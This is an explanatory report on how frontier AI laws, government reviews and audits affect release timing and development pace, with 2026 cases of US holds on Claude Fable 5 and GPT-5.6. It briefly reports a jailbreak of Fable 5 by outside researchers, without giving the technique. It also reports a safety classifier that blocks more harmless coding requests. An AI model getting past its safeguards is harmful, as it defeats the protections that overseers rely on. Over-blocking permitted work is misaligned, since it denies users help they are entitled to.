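# Effect of regulatory review and audit on the pace of frontier AI development

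## What does it mean for a rule to slow a frontier AI developer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their models write software, prove theorems and do parts of scientific research, and the same abilities could help an attacker break into computer networks or work on a biological weapon. Many governments therefore want someone other than the developer to examine the models. In a regulatory review, a public authority examines a model or its developer, before or after release, either because a law requires it or because the company agrees to it. In an independent audit, the examiner is neither the developer nor the government. Legal interpretation is the work lawyers, regulators and courts do to determine what an unclear rule requires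 in a particular case.

All of this takes time. A common complaint is that it delays technical progress by the same amount, and that rivals under lighter rules will use the time to catch up. Whether this is true of a given rule depends largely on when in a model's life the time is spent.

### From experiment to public release

Researchers begin work on a model by training small models to test ideas about data, design and training methods, and they keep what works. The computing power for these experiments, called experiment compute, is separate from that used for the final training run. Much of the field's progress starts with such experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that better software cuts the computing needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. Lawyers may advise on which data the researchers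 can use, but a reviewer has no finished model to test at this stage.

Pretraining comes next. In this single long run on a very large number of chips, the model learns to predict text and other data. Some laws impose duties based on how much computing the run uses, and copyright and privacy law apply to the data. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases by four American companies, found that data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data, was the main regulatory barrier behind late or missing releases in Europe.

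In later training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders can start testing checkpoints, the versions saved along the way, before the model is final. OpenAI gave outside "red-teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, checkpoints of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch.

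That date comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled from public documents and the blogger miclchen spot-checked. It covers only models whose testing windows the companies or testers disclosed. Most of the windows are for the next stage, safety testing, when the developer measures the model's dangerous abilities and tests its safeguards. Government testers and independent auditors usually join at this stage, and have had between a few days and about a month. METR, an independent evaluator, received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before the release in August 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch in February 2026, and CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, had one week. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment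 of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long, and the launch was not delayed to allow for them.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before public release, or without one. It has no fixed place in the sequence and can begin before testing ends. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), developers appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them, and some models may only ever be used internally.

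Many developers then make a limited release to chosen customers. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to everyone on October 13 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Sometimes no wider release follows. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document setting out a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, but gave the model only to selected partners. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* attributes this restriction to Anthropic's own judgement that broad release would not be responsible. Public release opens a model to paying users and to other companies' software. After that, an authority can still demand reports or order the model withdrawn.

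### Critical path and binding constraint

In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Only a delay on this chain moves the finishing date. Suppose that safety testing takes three weeks and preparing servers for customers takes five, and that both start when training ends. Testing could then take an extra week without postponing the launch, but preparing the servers could not.

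A rule can affect when a frontier developer releases its current model and when it completes the next one, and these dates depend on different steps. If the law forbids release without approval, approval is a required step before release, but it delays the release only if it finishes after all the other work being done in parallel. It need not delay the next model, because experiments for that model can start months before approval and continue regardless of it.

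The binding constraint is the only limit that would speed up development as a whole if it were relaxed. If a developer's chips sit idle until an official grants approval, faster review would speed it up and more chips would not. Abolishing review would not help a developer that already has its approvals and is waiting for chips. Real companies are less clear-cut, and the binding constraint can change within a single development cycle, from chips during pretraining to the time of a few specialists during testing.

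People can mean three things when they say that a rule "slows AI". The rule can delay a release. GovAI found that European users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-scoring model in the world, though programmers in Europe could use it through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans. That wait isn't evidence that Anthropic trained its next model any later. A rule can also delay development, so that the developer reaches a given capability later. Or it can raise the developer's costs without changing any dates, as when a compliance team writes documents while the engineers keep working.

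Costs and late releases can also slow development indirectly, by leaving a developer less money for its next model. In June 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that developers earn back a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each week of delay cuts into those months, and a developer with less revenue can buy less computing power for the next model. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if the developer is short of cash, which a company with eager investors may not be, and if its competitors avoid the same delay. If every leading company waits 30 days, the profitable period starts later but may not be shorter.

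### Progress inside the company while the public waits

An unreleased model may already be speeding up its developer's research. It can write code for experiments, look for errors in a training run or suggest what to try next. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during prerelease testing the models helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

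METR tried to measure the total effect by spending 11 weeks between August and October 2026 on internal performance data, staffing figures, surveys and interviews at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and it drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

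In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed what companies would do with models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. One participant described a company that never releases its large model but uses it to train the cheaper models it sells. Rivals with access to a model can also train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation, which gives companies another reason to hold back their strongest model.

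A review that stops only a model's public release still lets the developer's researchers use the model to build the next one. Such a review may even speed up their work a little, since chips that are not serving customers are free for research. A review that also barred internal use would take away a tool those researchers rely on.

### A 30-day review, worked through

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a new model every four months. A government then introduces a review that takes 30 days.

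Suppose first that work on the next model cannot begin until the review ends. This could happen because the rule forbids internal use before approval, or because the engineers who would start the next model are busy answering the reviewers' questions. A 30-day review then lengthens a four-month cycle to five months, so the developer finishes four models in 20 months instead of five, or 4/5 of its former output. In general, a blocking review of length *r* reduces the output of a developer with cycle length *T* to *T*/(*T* + *r*) of its former rate. The same 30 days would reduce output to 2/3 for a two-month cycle but only to 12/13 for a one-year cycle, so a fixed review period slows development proportionally more as cycles get shorter.

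If work instead continues during the review, every model reaches the public one month late, but the next one is still ready four months after the last. Customers stay one month behind where they would have been, and the gap does not grow.

The review may also run alongside testing that the developer had already planned, so there may be no delay if that testing takes 30 days or more. The time available for testing before release varies considerably between launches. A 30-day review of GPT-5 that began when METR received its first checkpoint would have ended two days after the actual release. A 30-day review of Claude Opus 4.6 that began when Apollo received its first checkpoint would have ended 18 days after release. Both estimates assume that reviewers accept an early checkpoint, which can differ meaningfully from the released version.

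### How much progress is 30 days?

Estimating the size of such delays requires a measure of progress. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of capability. The zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful, as the website Globaia explains.

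Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set a new high between September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, and June 2026. The line rises about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the older kind of model. At that rate, 30 days of progress is about 1.2 points (14 × 30/365). For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four months on average in early 2026.

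Applied to the illustration, and assuming that every cycle adds the same gain, the trend gives these figures:

| Arrangement | Time between releases | Index points gained per year | Points behind after one year | Points behind after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 4 months | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Next cycle waits for approval | 5 months | 11.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Work continues during review | 4 months | 14 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
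| Review fits inside planned testing | 4 months | 14 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are small compared with the uncertainty in the index. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the last model on the fitted line, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. After a year, an outsider would have trouble telling a developer that waits from one that keeps working.

The newest models have also beaten the trend. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174. The trend line predicted 168 for that week, so the model arrived about five months early, at the upper edge of Epoch's 90% interval. Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point", though OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined it at the top of the index. If the pace has doubled, 30 days of progress now adds about 2.3 points. High scores are also a limited measure. When Hong (2026),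 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### What evidence would show that review is the binding constraint?

The claim to test is that review, rather than compute or talent, limits how fast a frontier developer can improve its models. The most direct evidence would be a case where one of these limits changed and the others did not. If review is the limit, shortening it should bring the next model forward by roughly the time saved, while adding chips or researchers without shortening review should have little effect.

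Company records would help nearly as much. They would show whether training clusters stood idle during a review, and whether the next pretraining run began before or after the approval. A single public release date is a poor substitute because it does not show when the developer finished the model, but dates from several releases are useful. A rule that delays only release should push back every later release by the same amount, whereas a rule that slows development should lengthen the gaps between releases, and more so for the developers it covers than for those it does not.

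Another method is to compare release dates between countries. GovAI researchers found 68 cases in which a model came late or not at all to the EU or the UK and, using public sources, tentatively judged regulation the most likely reason in 56 of them. They measured delay against the US release date, so their method would show no delay from a rule that held up a model everywhere at once, as a US review before launch might. This limitation has mattered more since the US executive order of June 2026 on frontier models.

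METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to the records one would want. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If AI help with research speeds up development as a whole, research labour was probably one of the binding limits. Compute may still be another, since a developer can use its chips more effectively and still want more. The findings weaken the case that review was the main constraint on Anthropic's pace in 2026, but they do not rule out that the company would have moved even faster without review. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground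 that it could speed up other developers.

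## What do the laws in force require, and what does compliance cost?

No European or American statute on frontier models requires a developer to get official permission before releasing one. Most of the duties are to write, publish or file something by a deadline, though in Europe the developer must also finish its own risk assessment before launch. China requires a security assessment and a filing before a service is released to the public. A duty can delay a release only if it is due before launch, so the timing of these duties matters as much as the amount of work they involve.

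### Which developers and which duties

Lawmakers in Europe and the American states identify frontier models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives several reasons for this: compute roughly tracks capability, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10²⁶ and apply most duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All four count the compute used for fine-tuning and similar later training as well as for the original run.

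| Law | Threshold | Due by launch | Due at other times | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10²⁵ operations | Safety framework (two weeks before); full risk assessment; Model Report (may be 15 business days late) | Notice to the Commission; incident reports in 2 to 15 days; report updates | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
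| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Transparency report | Published framework; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports in 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Transparency report; disclosure statement on file | Same as California, but incident reports in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
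| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Transparency report; disclosure statement on file | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed; disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Public services able to sway opinion or mobilise people; no compute threshold | Security assessment; algorithm filing | Removing and reporting illegal content | Warnings, suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | In force since August 15, 2023 |

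### Europe: the developer assesses itself before launch

The EU places two levels of duty on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), every provider must document its model for the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body) and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

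The Act states these duties broadly. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to meet them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Under the Code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), a developer identifies the systemic risks, then analyses each one through tests and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

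A signatory must complete this loop before placing the model on the market, and must repeat it if the result is bad. This is the European duty most likely to delay a release. The decision stays with the developer, though, who does not need the AI Office's agreement before launch. Under the Code, signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only while they judge its risks acceptable, so in principle a developer could have to stop work on an unreleased model.

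The deadlines for paperwork are more flexible than those for assessment. A developer must approve its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages risk, at least two weeks before launch, but this causes no delay if it already has an approved framework. The Model Report is due by launch. Samwald and colleagues allow it to arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly submits an interim version, which must explain why the risks are acceptable. A developer that has finished testing but not the full report can therefore still launch on time.

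If a developer deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the new version. For companies that release a new version every few weeks, this could matter more than the duties at first launch. The Code reduces this burden by letting developers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies. Even without a change that large, a developer must update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless the models have not changed at all or a stronger one is due in less than a month.

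Incident reports only add work. A developer must file the first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within 15 for other serious harm.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and model access, order safeguards and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which could delay the provider far more than writing any report. For now, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical discussions with providers are the AI Office's "first tool of choice," and it keeps the formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. Data protection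 law, which GovAI linked to late European releases, imposes separate duties.

### The American states: publish by launch, report afterwards

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, but the governor vetoed it. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training, along with outside audits, and would have barred the release of models posing unreasonable catastrophic risk (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 keeps the disclosure requirements but does not include the bar on release.

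At launch, a frontier developer must still publish a transparency report. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers with less than $500 million in revenue to include seven simple items, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A larger developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may put all this in its system card. The report can delay a launch only if the card is late. Outside testing can begin before either document exists, because giving a model to evaluators does not count as deploying it.

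When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the revised act as aligned with California's law. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

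The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. None of California's duties is a condition on development itself. But the New York statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the Act doesn't require an official to approve it. A company that went 30 days without filing would face a penalty of up to $30,000. The state's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the burden could grow without another vote.

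Illinois copied the disclosure statement and added an audit. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has substantially met the law's framework and reporting duties. The audit adds work, but companies can release models without waiting for its result.

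Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model. The texts mostly support the second view, since their definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are nearly identical in wording, and one system card can serve all three states. The remaining differences concern who receives a report and how soon. A developer could apply the 72-hour deadline in all three states, which would be earlier than California requires.

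Developers are unlikely to avoid these laws by leaving the states that passed them, which lawmakers estimate make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty (2026)). Federal opposition is a larger source of uncertainty. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider more than minimally burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order repeals no state law, so developers still have to prepare for January 1.

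### China: a filing before the public gets access

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most general chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The technical standard for the assessment specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them about political content. In practice, regulators treat registration as a condition of public launch.

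The Chinese procedure is the closest of the five to prior approval and the most likely to delay a release. It has little direct effect on development, because the Measures exempt companies that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

The length of the procedure is poorly documented. The older rules on algorithm filing give the regulator 30 working days once an application is complete, but the Interim Measures set no time limit for the security assessment. The regulator's published lists include the date each service was registered but not the date the company applied. The early case of Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot gives a rough idea of the wait. Baidu presented it on March 16, 2023 and opened it to the public on August 31, five and a half months later. Much of that wait came from the lack of a procedure, since the Measures had been in force for only 16 days by then. Later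 applicants may have had shorter or longer waits.

### What compliance costs

The most quoted figures concern a different part of the EU's law. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites an estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and another that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% comes from a 2021 study for the Commission by Laurer and colleagues, who estimated the cost of the staff time needed to meet each requirement in the draft law and compared it with the cost of developing a reference system, about €170,000. The 17% figure assumes that the company was not already doing any of the required work.

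Those estimates were for the law's "high-risk" category, which covers uses such as screening job applicants. The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so the estimates could not include the cost of such rules. The 17% figure also can't be applied to the cost of a training run, because most of the work in writing a risk report does not grow with the number of chips used. For a $500 million run, it would give a compliance cost of $85 million. Laurer and colleagues also assumed a company that had to start its testing from nothing, whereas frontier developers already did much of that testing.

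The California legislature's analysts estimated what SB 53 would cost the state but not what it would cost developers. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants to handle reports and enforce the law (Office of Senate Floor Analyses). That figure is the department's own budget request, and departments have reasons to ask for more than they need, but it is still a useful guide to scale because officials must read roughly what the companies write. New York and Illinois will pass their administrative costs on to the large developers. If one of those offices also cost $2 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000.

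A developer's own costs will be higher, because testing a model takes more work than reviewing the test reports. Suppose, generously, that complying with the laws of the EU and all three states takes 50 full-time people at $500,000 a year each, about twice what California budgeted per post. The team would cost $25 million a year. Supporters of SB 53 put the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a year of compliance would equal 5% of the cost of a $500 million training run. Yearly spending is a better comparison, since the team works all year. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. The team would cost less than 0.4% of that, and it would need 140 people to reach 1%.

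The figure of 50 people is a guess, but even if it is far off, money would still be a weak explanation for slower development at the biggest companies. Producing the same documents can take a much larger share of a small firm's budget.

The fines give some idea of which law a company would delay a launch to obey. California's $1 million penalty is less than a week's revenue for even the smallest covered company, which takes in about $9.6 million a week at the $500 million annual minimum. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a European fine could reach $600 million. Reputation and the risk of lawsuits matter too, but based on the fines alone, the European duties are the ones worth delaying a launch to meet.

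### Do the laws mostly codify what developers already did?

The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, and its allies argued that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Sponsors have an interest in making a bill's requirements sound light, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet were among the bill's opponents. But the texts of the laws give the claim some support. The California and New York statutes both include a finding that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, and all three states accept an ordinary system card as the transparency report. OpenAI was giving outside testers access to GPT-4o in March 2024, before any of these duties applied.

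Releases since then also fit the claim. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 a month after SB 53 took effect, following outside tests that lasted days, and the best models of late 2026 arrived ahead of Epoch's trend. A delay of several months per model would probably have shown up in these releases, but a delay of several days would not.

The claim is weaker for developers that did less. The same legislative finding adds that not every developer's disclosures were consistent or sufficient. A company that used to publish its safety results weeks after launch must now have them ready at launch. Before 2026, a company could drop a test from its own framework when a rival was about to launch. In California, failing to follow the framework is now a violation, which could delay a release when a company is most tempted to hurry.

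However, a developer may amend its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could in principle change the rule, launch, and explain afterwards. Having to defend the change in public may be enough to deter some companies.

The European Code adds more to existing practice than the other laws do. Its Model Report must contain much more than a typical public summary. The developer must justify its safety margin, describe its plans for developing the model over the next six months, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments "merit significant investment of time and resources". Of the laws now in force in the West, the Code is the most likely to have added measurable time before launch.

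### The same few people

Compliance could still delay a launch even if it costs little and the duties are familiar, because a company with plenty of money can be short of people who understand its riskiest model. The staff who can explain why a biological-weapons test is reassuring are often those who ran it, and senior managers need their advice before approving the release. Time spent on a report may leave these staff less time to give that advice.

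Most of the required writing falls outside the launch period. A developer that releases three models in 2028 and operates in the EU and all three states would owe three system cards and three European Model Reports, all tied to launches. It would also owe twelve quarterly summaries of internal-use risk (four for each state), a framework review, an audit and a renewed disclosure statement in Illinois. Of these roughly 21 scheduled documents, only the six tied to launches would take time directly from release work. The developer could also write one summary each quarter and submit largely the same text to all three states.

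Incident reports are harder to plan for. If a serious security breach happened in launch week, the specialists trying to contain it could also have to send one report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and another to the AI Office within five days. But the breach itself would probably delay the launch more than the reporting would.

The Code offers some protection to researchers. Under it, a senior manager who does not also run research or product development should support and monitor risk management, and the board should make sure that the people responsible have enough staff and computing power. Lawyers and junior staff can draft much of the text. Marino and Lane propose software that would continuously check a system against the law and repair violations, because they argue that manual compliance cannot keep pace with systems that keep changing. Their paper presents a design, and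 the tests have not yet been built, so there is little evidence in it of how much time such tools would save.

No developer has published time records showing how often this conflict arises. Suppose four people must approve every launch, and the reports take each of them three working days in the final month. If they have no spare time, the launch is delayed by three days, or about 0.1 points of progress on Epoch's trend. There is no delay if they would otherwise have been waiting for test results. Hiring a fifth expert would help only if the company could find one and would let that person approve a release.

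## How long have US government reviews held up frontier models?

In June 2026, the federal government kept two frontier models from the public, one for 19 days and the other for 13, although US law does not require permission to release such models. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 after launch because of an export-control directive. OpenAI postponed the general launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Both cases came within weeks of an executive order that promised a voluntary review system.

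### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies until August 1 to create classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".

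By the same date, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners with officials. The text states that nothing in this section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

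The order's 30 days were a compromise. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

Public release can come later than day 30, because the period ends when trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have it before everyone else. If they had it for two weeks after a full 30-day government review, the public would get it 44 days after the government did. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to plan for the 30 days and customers to prepare for delays. The review may cause no delay if it overlaps with the developer's own testing.

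The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part. Levi and colleagues expect them to face some disadvantages, such as being less competitive for government contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal by major developers among the possible gaps in coverage, along with a review too short to find the risks.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: 19 days offline

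Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order and well before the framework was due. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the order's first test case.

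Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a timeline. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had "jailbroken" the new model, meaning they had found a way past its safeguards. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter placing them under export controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

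The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. To comply, Anthropic cut off everyone, including American customers, who could in principle have kept the models.

Officials blame Anthropic's attitude more than the flaw. The senior official quoted by Fox Business said the company had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes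 another official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort".

There were other concerns too. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official says the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

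Anthropic disputes most of this. Its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and describes the jailbreak as narrow. The company reports that later tests showed several weaker models could find the same software flaws. In one case Amazon's researchers had also obtained code demonstrating an attack, and Anthropic says every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says that the government had explicitly approved the launch, but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials knew the date and did not object.

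Anthropic's technical case is better supported than the government's. Anthropic names the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the work. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it, though Anthropic had chosen to share it with her. Officials have published no comparable evidence. Outsiders have only the two sides' accounts of whether Anthropic refused to cooperate that Friday.

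The suspension ended in stages. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations on June 26, after two weeks. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the suspension began. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds this down to two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* calls it a "roughly three-week freeze". Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

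Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The product therefore returned slightly less useful for ordinary programming, which the length of the delay doesn't measure. According to The Next Web, the Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. It is unclear how much the classifier, the commitments or progress on the government's own defenses contributed to the decision.

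### GPT-5.6: 13 days with selected customers only

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked it to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

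About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 at first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says more mildly that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. It also says that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

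CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", and OpenAI launched the model publicly two days later. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) also describes a launch postponed while US officials reviewed security risks.

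OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for about a month before June 26, so officials were involved for roughly six weeks. Only the last 13 days delayed the public release. The earlier month overlapped with OpenAI's own preparations, which included several weeks of searching for weaknesses. The previews included meetings with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and may not have given officials the hands-on access the order describes.

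The government probably caused all 13 days of delay, because OpenAI had judged the model ready. OpenAI's tests had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety policy. At the rate of progress in Epoch AI's trend, the 13 days put customers 0.5 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Fable's 19 days put them 0.7 points behind.

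### A finished framework that the public cannot read

The first two cases took place before the voluntary framework existed. An official said on August 3 that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

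Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House the next day to go through the framework, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Officials told the companies that it covers only closed models and exempts open-weight models for now. Participants were still discussing whether to hold another meeting, so the text may not have been final.

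Only the companies present were to receive the details of the framework. In September a coalition of groups from left and right asked the administration to publish them. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors established companies, since developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. The text was still secret when CBS News checked on September 10. It was also secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The administration does not appear to have released it by early December.

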